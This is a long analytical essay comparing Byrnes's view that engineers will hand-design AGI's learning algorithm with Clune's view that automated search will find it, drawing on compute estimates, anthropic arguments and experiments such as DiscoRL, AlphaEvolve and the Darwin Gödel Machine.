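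Byrnes's reading fits the examples better, because in each one people devised the general method that beat hand-coded knowledge. Clune's extension could still be correct, but it would need evidence that searching for learning methods also improves reliably with more computation.

### What the existence proof proves

Clune's other reason for optimism is that searching for general intelligence is the only approach we can be certain will work, because it has already worked once. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a form of this argument in 1976, and the philosopher David Chalmers set out a version in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments. The first is that blind evolution produced intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that people will be able to repeat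 evolution's work by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. Only the second supports the creation claim, since Byrnes could accept the first and still expect engineers to solve the problem by design.

Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not especially hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom object that our own existence is poor evidence for this. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. People on a planet where intelligence evolves easily would find the same thing, so neither group can infer from this observation which kind of universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

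The strength of the objection depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be vastly more such observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will distrust a principle that can override almost any evidence from biology. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some class. If the class is evolved intelligent beings, every member will find that its ancestors evolved intelligence, however hard that was, so the fact that we evolved doesn't favour either the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily or the hypothesis that it rarely does.

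Under self-sampling, the useful evidence comes from outside our own ancestry. For example, we could have evolved on a planet without echolocation, so the selection effect doesn't interfere with what we infer from finding it on Earth. Suppose that, before looking, we consider it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

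Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent after their ancestors separated from ours. We could have existed even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so their intelligence suggests that reaching that level from the worm-like ancestor was not extraordinarily hard.

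This evidence covers only what evolved after the common ancestor. That ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and it may have had other lucky features that made intelligence easier to build later. Eyes, for instance, evolved in many separate lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Octopus brains might also work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thought. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists three explanations that remain possible: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be very hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain.

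The last step is hard to assess because no other species has taken it independently, though this may only be because the first species to take it prevents others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways it could have been hard, and so should raise our confidence that AGI is feasible.

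### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if evolution wasn't lucky, repeating it could take an impossible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons at any one time, and raise the figure to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. They estimate that simulating a billion years of such nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons have to be. But the figures they quote for computation per neuron put the low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

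An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. But their figure for the computation needed leaves out simulating bodies and surroundings. If evolution on Earth was extremely lucky, a reliable search would also have to simulate a vast number of planets.

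In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Such an AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimates assume the architectures and algorithms of 2020, as Ahuja and Schmidt explain in a later review. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

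The evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. According to the textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. This gives a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and she put a weight of 10% on this anchor. Epoch AI defines the lifetime anchor as the computation a human brain performs while it matures. Cotra assumed this takes 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At her central estimate of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP.

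Training runs have already passed the smaller figure. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶. That is roughly 500 lifetimes, but the evolution anchor is still about 200 trillion times larger.

The lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed to run a learning algorithm as good as the brain's once someone has it, while the evolution anchor estimates the computation needed to find such an algorithm from almost nothing. PaLM's training used more computation than a brain does in a lifetime but didn't produce an AGI, presumably because PaLM learned less efficiently than a brain. The reader who had objected to the aviation comparison gave an estimate between the two anchors. Because progress in meta-learning had been slow, this reader expected a fully automated approach to need about 10³³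 operations rather than 10²⁸, but didn't conclude that it would fail.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021, arguing that evolution, brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one will need from how much another used. His objection applies most strongly to treating an anchor as a forecast. The evolution anchor might still serve as a rough upper limit, but only if intelligence was not a fluke and a simulated environment that takes little compute to run would be enough.

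Developers have no prospect of using 10⁴¹ FLOP, so an automated search would have to use far less compute than evolution did. Current training runs get much of their advantage from things evolution never had, including a network design, an update rule that uses exact gradients, and a huge library of human writing. People devised the network design and the update rule, so the more of the reduction in compute comes from these two, the less design work is left for the search.

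## Why expect engineers to design AGI instead?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares two ways of creating a somewhat brain-like AGI. He thinks one part of the brain, mainly the neocortex, runs an algorithm that learns a model of the world and plans actions likely to bring reward. Another part calculates the reward, among many other jobs. In his first scenario, an automated search finds both parts at once, as a black box that the programmers can't separate into parts. In the second, engineers figure out the learning algorithm separately, write its code, and add their own reward function, which they adjust by trial and error.

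Only the first scenario resembles evolution, and Byrnes thinks the second is much more likely. He bases this on how people have built things before, what automated search is good at, how long each trial would take, and how slowly the finished black box would run.

### How people have built things before

Byrnes gives several examples of engineers imitating nature. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, and the first robot builders copied animal limbs with hinges and motors. Neither used an evolution-like search. As far as Byrnes knows, chemists working on artificial photosynthesis do use automated search, but only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in one spot of a structure that people have already designed.

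Byrnes grants that machine learning may differ from these fields, but he notes that people invented, understood and programmed all its well-known learning algorithms, including convolutional networks and PPO. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned by a complicated mixture of techniques. Byrnes says people wrote every part of that mixture, except perhaps the values of some settings.

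Shah asked how GPT-3's in-context learning, which training had produced, fitted into this history. Byrnes partly conceded the point in a note added to his essay. As text passes through GPT-3's 96 layers, the model in a sense learns things in the earlier layers and applies them in the later ones, and an automated search found this ability. He doesn't count it because he doubts that this kind of learning could be enough for AGI by itself. So the precedent holds for methods of changing a network's weights, and it applies to AGI only if AGI needs to learn that way. Critics also mentioned searches over learning rules, including one by Co-Reyes and colleagues in 2021, but Byrnes thought that search had only filled a gap in a program written mostly by humans.

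Byrnes explains why people haven't yet written the learning algorithm for an AGI by comparing it to GPT-3, which nobody had in 2015 because nobody had invented the transformer. He expects further inventions of that kind. He argues that evolution took billions of years to produce a technological civilisation, even if the algorithm is manageable, because a good learning algorithm also needs a suitable reward function, enough neurons and the right surroundings. For humans, those surroundings included a culture full of ideas, which was slow to get started because early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas unless others listened, or by listening unless others shared. AGI developers can start with that culture already in place.

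Developments since 2021 have mostly added to the precedent. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. People devised all of these, but the reasoning models are a mixed case because people let them reason at length and training shaped much of how they do it.

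### What automated search is good at

Byrnes needs to explain why engineers would design AGI's learning algorithm themselves instead of using automated search to find it. Engineers already write learning algorithms that find the rules for recognising a truck in a photograph, so they don't have to write those rules by hand. By the same logic, they could write a learning algorithm that finds a better learning algorithm, and let that one learn to do everything a person can.

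He answers that automated design works best for algorithms that are quick to run and extremely complicated, such as image classifiers. A computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, so a search can try millions of versions, and the classifier needs more detail about the shapes and colours of things than any person could write out. A learning algorithm, by contrast, often runs for weeks on a supercomputer, but it rests on a few general principles that people can discover and write down. Examples are that things seen before will probably turn up again, and that things consist of other things and tend to be localised in space and time.

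The claim about cost is hard to dispute, but the claim about simplicity depends on what counts as the learning algorithm. Shah agreed with Byrnes that GPT-3 shows how much a simple, well-understood training method can learn. But he thought that when people read a book, they learn faster by using a separate ability to learn from language. In his view, the brain's basic rule for adjusting synapses has produced this ability, which works like a black box rather than a simple method.

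Byrnes replied that this ability never operates alone, because it still works by changing synapses according to a rule set by the genome. Shah agreed but thought this was beside the point, just as it would be to explain an AGI by how its chip changes values in memory. He said that once people have schools, courses and practice exercises, they have moved on to a qualitatively new kind of learning.

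Byrnes has the stronger argument about people, because their elaborate study skills grow out of a simpler algorithm during a single lifetime. Evolution didn't have to find those skills separately, and engineers wouldn't have to either. Shah's argument is stronger for language models, because their elaborate skills come from training, which is itself the automated search.

In Byrnes's view of the brain, "simple" is also a relative term. He thinks an AGI will need several modules that do different kinds of calculation, much as the hippocampus replays memories and the basal ganglia handle reinforcement learning. He argues that programmers have already built learning algorithms with all of these components. That is some evidence that people can design the parts, but it doesn't show how hard it is to make them work together, which was Clune's worry about the manual path.

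### How many trials a search would get

Suppose the finished AGI must be able to build up its knowledge of the world without help from the search that designed it. What the search can do then depends on where each candidate gets its starting knowledge, and Byrnes divides the possibilities into numbered cases.

In Case 2, every candidate starts with no knowledge. Byrnes puts human evolution in this case because he thinks people are born with a bias towards noticing certain patterns but with little or no knowledge of the world. His evidence is that the genome is small compared with the neocortex's 100 trillion synapses. That comparison needs correcting because synapses are a poor measure of stored information.

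Adults can plausibly store far more information than they inherit. The genome has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it can hold about six billion bits for the whole body. Even if the neocortex needed 10,000 synapses to store one bit, it would still hold ten billion. But comparing these amounts doesn't show how valuable the inherited information is. A few thousand bits that direct a baby's attention to faces and voices might save a great deal of learning.

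If candidates start from nothing, each trial has to last long enough for the candidate to learn about the world. Byrnes admits that no law of physics prevents a machine from doing this in a millisecond, but he thinks weeks or months per trial is a safe minimum and wouldn't be surprised if it took more than a year. People take many years, with a brain that may be equivalent to a supercomputer, and the early versions of an AGI algorithm would barely work.

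If each trial takes a month, a search that tries one candidate at a time gets 120 trials in ten years. When each trial shows only whether the new version is better than the old one, the search gains at most one bit per trial, or 120 bits in total.

Running a thousand candidates in parallel gives 120,000 trials in ten years, but still only 120 rounds. Picking the best of a thousand in each round gains about ten bits, so the search gains about 1,200 bits in total. A search that learned from every candidate, as evolution strategies do, could gain up to 120,000 bits, but only if each trial settled a separate yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand.

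Nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a learning algorithm good enough for AGI. The genome suggests a rough upper limit of six billion. Byrnes's guess of hundreds or a few thousand bits covers only the connections between regions of the neocortex. As an illustration, a program of 5,000 lines with 30 bits of real choice in each line would take 150,000 bits to specify. A search that gained 1,200 bits every ten years would need 1,250 years to find them all. If engineers wrote all but the last 1,000 bits, the same search could find the rest in under ten years, but it would be adjusting a program that people had designed.

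Byrnes reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. With so few trials, he argues, an outer algorithm could only tune settings within a narrow family of human designs. AlphaStar's outer algorithm could design much more because it had many gigabytes of information from the games its agents played. He also doubts that programmers would wait years while a search made one change after another. They would look at each result, form a hypothesis about what went wrong and run small tests, and so learn more from each run than a search that uses only a score.

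This argument is in tension with the previous one, because the simpler the principles of learning are, the fewer bits a search needs to find them. If the core of the algorithm takes only 1,000 bits to specify in some suitable programming language, a thousand parallel runs might be enough. Byrnes could answer that choosing a language in which the solution is so short already takes a lot of human design.

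Developers could avoid the long wait by letting candidates inherit knowledge. In Case 3, they revise the learning algorithm but usually keep whatever the previous version had learned. Byrnes finds this plausible, but he thinks people would have to design the data structure that holds the knowledge so that the new version could use it, and that structure is a large part of how an AGI works. In Case 4, people also build the starting knowledge, which constrains the design even more. In both cases, the search is again limited to variations on a human design.

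One commenter doubted that people would have to design the data structure. He had imagined an evolutionary search in which AIs could copy chunks of their learned brains into their offspring, and he saw no reason it wouldn't work. Byrnes replied that if the learning algorithm and the learned content are freely mixed, they are hard to tell apart. A search for a better algorithm might change knowledge by mistake, or leave a faulty piece of the algorithm alone because it looked like knowledge. He said this didn't disprove the idea, but he still thought it "unlikely". His two remaining cases, in which the outer algorithm either never stops running or supplies the starting knowledge itself, depend on whether a trained model can keep learning on its own.

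Current practice partly supports the time argument. Pope points out that developers get the best known results from a fixed amount of computation by training one big model, rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. So full-scale trials are rare. But he adds that developers can tune the training process on small models first, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Trials on small models are much quicker, and an automated search could use them too, as long as what works in a small model also works in a large one.

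Byrnes's later estimates weaken the argument further. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a brain-like AGI could go from random starting weights to the level of an adult human in about two weeks. He expects this to take a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. If PaLM is typical of that year, each run would need roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The computation used for Grok 4 would then be enough for about 200,000 complete runs, and ten years would be long enough for 260 consecutive rounds of runs.

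The two positions can be partly reconciled. His guess of two weeks is for an algorithm that engineers have already sped up and spread across many chips, whereas a search would have to test candidates before anyone had done that work. But he also expects engineers to do most of that work early, while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant, so the slow stage may not last long. If his later figures are right, the shortage of trials is no longer a strong reason to rule out a search.

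Byrnes had already argued in 2021 that human designers also benefit when experiments take little computation. One giant government project might be able to search blindly through machine code, he wrote, but thousands of students and employees can try out ideas that need little computation. He therefore expects approaches that need less computation to produce AGI first, other things being equal. This argument still holds after his change of estimate, because it depends on how many people can experiment rather than on how long a run takes.

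### How fast the result would run

Byrnes's last argument is about how fast the finished AGI would run, regardless of how hard it was to find. He notes that if two computers run networks with the same architecture, one trained to predict English words and the other to predict pixels, their processors carry out almost the same operations in the same order, but on different numbers. If one computer instead runs a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, and the other runs quicksort, which sorts a list, their processors do completely different things.

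He thinks this comes from how the programs were written and compiled, not from how different the algorithms are. People wrote the Fourier transform and quicksort as two separate programs, and a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, found a suitable way to run each. The two networks came from a single program, which the compiler had to translate in a way that works for any set of weights.

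A programmer could make the Fourier transform and quicksort use identical steps by writing both as inputs to one simulated general-purpose computer. They would still give the right answers, but probably many orders of magnitude more slowly. Byrnes also imagines the reverse, in which a superintelligent compiler finds that part of a network with trillions of weights is a roundabout imitation of computer memory. It rewrites that part to use the chip's real memory, making it run a billion times faster. No such compiler exists, and he doesn't expect one before AGI.

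A search over the weights of a large recurrent network can in principle find any algorithm, but it has to build that algorithm mostly out of matrix multiplications, the network's main operation. If the algorithm needs to sort a list and the programmers didn't know that, the search has to find a way to sort with the operations available. Some algorithms happen to fit the network well. For example, the update rule of one type of Hopfield network, which recalls stored patterns, is equivalent to the attention step in a transformer, so a transformer could run it efficiently. But Byrnes expects an AGI to need many different kinds of calculation, and he thinks at least some would run inefficiently on the hardware and slow down everything else. A team that designed the same algorithm by hand could write efficient code for each part.

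The reader who objected to the aviation comparison expected a much smaller overhead. Developers can pick an architecture that suits the most efficient chips available, and the model can then learn during training to use the operations those chips do well. For any two algorithms, the overhead is at most about twofold, since a chip could contain a circuit for each. A third and fourth algorithm could raise it, but the reader expected one fixed circuit layout to run almost any algorithm people care about with an overhead well under tenfold.

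Byrnes answered with the example of tree search, which requires a program to keep track of its position, play through part of an imaginary game, then go back and update its model. He thought an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, could do this only by something close to simulating a general-purpose computer. He found it just as hard to imagine an LSTM storing a large database of past games and learning from replays of them. He conceded that someone could investigate the question in more detail, and that nobody would use a plain LSTM for this because better architectures exist. But he took the second point as support for his view, since people had invented those architectures.

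Neither of them had measured the overhead, so the argument remains a plausible guess. Language models can also avoid part of the problem by writing and running code. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, the host describes AI agents that write software and run it for him, and Byrnes says he asks language models for small scripts. A model that can write a sorting program and run it on an ordinary processor doesn't have to sort long lists inside its own weights. Its own thinking still happens in the weights, so any overhead on that thinking would remain.

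### What Byrnes expects now

*Foom & Doom 1* still predicts that AGI will run on a compact learning algorithm, and adds that today's language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. He bases this on the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets.

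Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to what people already know but not far past it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. He doesn't think a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that good ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, and that a short, elegant mathematical proof can still take decades to find. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the argument that people will design the algorithm because it is simple, since a simple algorithm may still be too hard for people to find. Byrnes acknowledged in 2021 that someone who believed this could still bet on automated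 search.

In 2021 he was more confident about how much progress people had made. His essay mentioned a further, more speculative argument, which he didn't spell out, that the engineers' route was "already happening and well on its way to completion". That remark has aged worse than anything else in the essay. In 2025 he wrote that nobody knows how the cortex works, that dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another, and that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

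He has also softened his view of language models. In the 2026 interview he withdraws his earlier prediction that they would plateau, since chess programs keep improving at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He supposes that language models' current abilities would have surprised him if he had had to guess them in advance. But he still thinks that building new concepts on top of new concepts without limit requires weights that keep changing, and that this will take a different kind of AI.

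Others doubt that the change has to be so large. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI will very likely still use neural networks, and probably deep learning. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had modelled the basal ganglia thought language models were mainly missing something like the brain's deeper structures, and expected AGI to be a language model with extra parts. Another commenter complained that Byrnes's most controversial claims rest only on his intuition.

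If AGI is a language model with extra parts, people will probably have designed those parts, while gradient descent will have produced most of what the language model contributes. Byrnes's prediction would then be about half right. It would be more clearly wrong if a larger language model became an AGI without a new learning algorithm, and used abilities it had picked up in training to keep learning.

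AI systems might also design the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects language models to help with the research only as tools, like search engines and programming libraries. If he is wrong, the designers will not be people. But an AI that reasons its way to a new learning algorithm is still doing engineering, so the evolution analogy would fit it no better than it fits a human researcher.

Byrnes does not claim that an AGI designed by people would be transparent or safe. In 2021 he wrote that he had no idea which of his two scenarios would make it easier to build a safe AGI. When an interviewer pressed him in 2026 for a probability of doom, he reluctantly said 90%.

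## What has automated search designed so far?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes cited temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, as an example of a learning algorithm that people invented. A critic in the comments pointed out that *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) described an evolutionary search over learning rules, and asked why this didn't count as search inventing TD learning.

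### Evolving a loss function

A TD learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward it will collect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. Once it has acted, it knows the reward r and the new situation s′. It can then compare its old estimate with a better-informed target, which is r plus its highest estimate for any action in s′. Training reduces the squared gap between them:

L = δ², where δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′))

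The discount γ, usually slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Q′ is an older copy of the estimates, which keeps the target steady. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 6 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Training therefore raises the estimate.

Co-Reyes and colleagues let the search find L. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a maximum or applying a neural network. The search repeatedly drew 25 candidates at random from a population of 300, copied the best with one random change, and discarded the oldest member of the population. It scored each new candidate by using it to train agents on simple tasks, starting with balancing a pole on a cart. The search evaluated around 20,000 candidates in about 72 hours on 300 processors.

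Starting from random programs and using two training tasks, the search arrived at exactly the TD loss. With pole balancing as the only task, it found the same formula without γ. Other runs started from DQN, DeepMind's 2013 method for learning Atari games, which already uses the TD loss. One of these runs produced a new rule, DQNReg:

L = δ² + 0.1 · Q(s, a)

The extra term lowers the estimates, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate. On four Atari games, DQNReg outscored three methods that people had designed, even though the search had used only small tasks without images. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, and the next best method scored 44,127. The researchers took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the margins are less reliable than those from a direct comparison. They could explain why the new rule worked, and noted that it resembled methods people had recently proposed.

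Byrnes replied that to run DQNReg he would first have to write many thousands of lines of code, all based on what people know about reinforcement learning. He would then add the loss function, which by his calculation contains at most 104 bits. He wasn't surprised that the search found TD learning, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a search language that could express known algorithms.

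His figure may be too low. The language has 26 operations, so choosing one for each of 20 places takes about 94 bits, and the search must also choose where each operation gets its inputs. But even a few hundred bits would be a small part of the whole program, and DQNReg differs from DQN by only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Byrnes is right that people did most of the design, although the search did find TD learning without anyone putting it in the starting population, as the critic says.

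The critic also mentioned *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which gave its search much less to start with. People supplied the tasks, basic mathematical operations, and a program structure with separate parts for setup, prediction and learning. Starting from empty programs, evolution found neural networks trained by gradient descent. In runs that started from a working algorithm, it added a form of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) on tasks that needed it, and a falling learning rate on tasks that required fast progress.

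*AutoML-Zero* is better evidence than DQNReg that a search can find basic principles of learning. But its tasks were small, such as sorting tiny photographs into two categories, and people had long known about its main discovery, gradient descent.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) describes a search for update rules that might replace basic concepts such as TD learning. The method learned a rule from simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule also worked on Atari games. In 2021, Byrnes allowed that some meta-learning research might go beyond adjusting human designs, but thought it telling that, as far as he knew, none of it had led to state-of-the-art results. A larger project from the same line of research, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, has since achieved such results with a rule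 called DiscoRL, which outperformed many existing rules.

Reinforcement learning agents usually make predictions with meanings that people chose, such as the value of an action. DiscoRL agents also make predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network thus plays the role of the TD formula in DQN.

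The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. A large population of agents learns from it at the same time, each in its own environment. The system uses their performance to calculate how to change each of the meta-network's weights so that the agents will do better. Afterward, developers can use the meta-network to train new agents in environments that were not used to train it.

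Oh and colleagues first developed a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then tested it unchanged on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They tried both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and that the rule improved as they added more environments and more varied ones. An outside paper, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), also says that Disco103 matched or surpassed human-designed rules on Atari, Procgen and Crafter, but that nobody knew how it would perform alongside a teammate that is also learning.

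People still decided what the meta-network reads and outputs, designed the agents' networks, and used gradient descent to train both the agents and the meta-network. They also had the agents learn some auxiliary predictions with fixed meanings, including the standard prediction of each action's value.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested agents without the auxiliary part on Catch, a simple grid game. On an 8×8 grid with unchanging rules, the agents ended up performing just as well without it. On a 16×16 grid, their final performance fell by 0.76 on a normalised scale. So at least in the larger version of this toy game, the parts that the search designed could not match the full system on their own.

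People also designed the environments, as Gaspard (2026) points out in *GREMLIN* about the 103 games used to discover Disco103. He tried replacing them with 16 environments generated by neural networks with random weights. His limited budget required smaller agents than DiscoRL's, and he concluded that it was still unclear whether longer training would make the resulting rule competitive. This result is consistent with Clune's expectation that environments would be the hardest part of automating the design of AGI.

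DiscoRL comes closer to the lead-designer condition than the evolved loss functions do. Its learning rule is spread across a network's weights, so nobody can read it like a formula. The researchers found that some of its discovered predictions anticipate large rewards and how varied the agent's later choices will be, but they had to investigate it much as people investigate a brain. Byrnes had argued that searching for learning algorithms is too slow to provide the information needed to specify such a black box. DiscoRL partly avoids this limit because it computes a gradient for every weight in the meta-network, whereas an evolutionary search gets only a score for each candidate.

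### Planning inside a Sokoban player

Searches can also produce an algorithm without anyone asking for one. Byrnes doubted that a black box would develop tree search, or that a plain LSTM could run anything like it efficiently. Experiments with Sokoban come close to testing this.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead is valuable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network called a DRC to play it. They used model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they gave the network no simulator of the game and no planning procedure. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the DRC did better than any other model-free agent and rivalled agents such as MuZero, which uses a human-written tree search.

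Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behaviour that it was planning. It solved 4.7% more levels when they showed it the opening position ten times before letting it move, which gave it longer to process the puzzle. Simple reflexes wouldn't benefit from the extra time. But the result didn't show what the network was doing with that time.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a DRC using probes, simple formulas that predict something from a network's activations. The probes could predict moves the agent would make later. When the researchers changed the activations that encoded these moves, the agent's later actions changed too, so the network was using the plan to choose its actions. The agent had learned to walk in circles before difficult sequences, which gave it more steps to plan. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence of plans in 2025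 with their own probes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and explains much of the network's method. The network's memory contains several copies of the board, which the researchers call path channels. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there should go up. At each step, the network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few moves, so an alternative can form.

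Nobody designed this method, and researchers took about six years to describe it. That fits Byrnes's picture of programmers who don't know what their system does internally. It also shows that training can produce a planning method suited to the network's operations. A tree search follows one line of play, returns to an earlier position and tries another. The DRC instead extends many paths across the whole board at once, which is easy for a convolutional network because it applies the same operation at every square.

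This weakens Byrnes's argument about efficiency, but doesn't refute it. The DRC's designers gave it a layout that matches the board and several rounds of processing for each move, so it isn't a plain LSTM. The planning method it learned isn't ordinary tree search. It also plans without learning anything lasting from its plans, so it isn't an example of training producing a new learning algorithm.

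### Reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a more general case. It trained a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the output had the required format. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and switched approaches. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem.

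Nobody had programmed R1-Zero to backtrack, but it may not have learned to do so from reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found passages of apparent self-correction in the output of DeepSeek's base model, which had only been through pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) compared several models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it is already capable of.

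Some of the base models' success may be luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess correctly. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers also found evidence against the conclusion. They trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that its starting version had failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible if short training mainly selects among existing habits and longer training can build new ones.

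Either way, gradient descent put the reasoning into the weights. But if most of it came from pretraining, R1-Zero probably learned it from text in which people work through problems, notice mistakes and start again. Much of its method would then come from people, even though no engineer wrote it. Evolution produced the human ability to reason without any examples of reasoning to copy.

### When the designer is another AI

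In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write the mutations in an evolutionary search. A model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to the code. An automatic test scores the results, and the best programs go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. People chose the problem and supplied the test and the starting code.

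AlphaEvolve has since designed learning algorithms too. According to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, it found new methods for games with hidden information, such as poker. A common approach to these games keeps a running total of how much better each unchosen action would have done, and favours the actions with the highest totals. AlphaEvolve's version, VAD-CFR, adjusts the weight on old results according to how unstable recent ones have been. The summary describes the new mechanisms as non-intuitive and says they outperformed the best existing methods.

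*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models in much the same way that Co-Reyes and colleagues used random mutation. Its candidates are complete, executable update rules that can include extra networks, so its search space is much larger than a graph of 20 operations allows. But the agent's network architecture, the optimiser that applies the updates and the training loop stay fixed, so the search still fills in only part of a system designed by people, though a larger part than before.

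The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues (including Clune) introduced in 2025, keeps a growing collection of coding agents and repeatedly picks one to modify its own program. The new agent joins the collection if it still works, and a coding test measures its ability. Over many rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The agents rewrote only the software around a language model, not the model's weights. People can read the changes and see why they help.

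These systems are partly search and partly engineering. Like natural selection, they keep whatever scores well, even if a change works for a different reason than the one in the language model's explanation. But the model's proposals are far from random, because it was trained on a vast amount of code and research. Suppose one in a million random changes improves a program, while one in a hundred of the model's suggestions does. Finding an improvement then takes about 20 bits of selection with random changes and about 7 with the model's suggestions. The model's knowledge supplies the other 13 bits, and much of that knowledge came from people.

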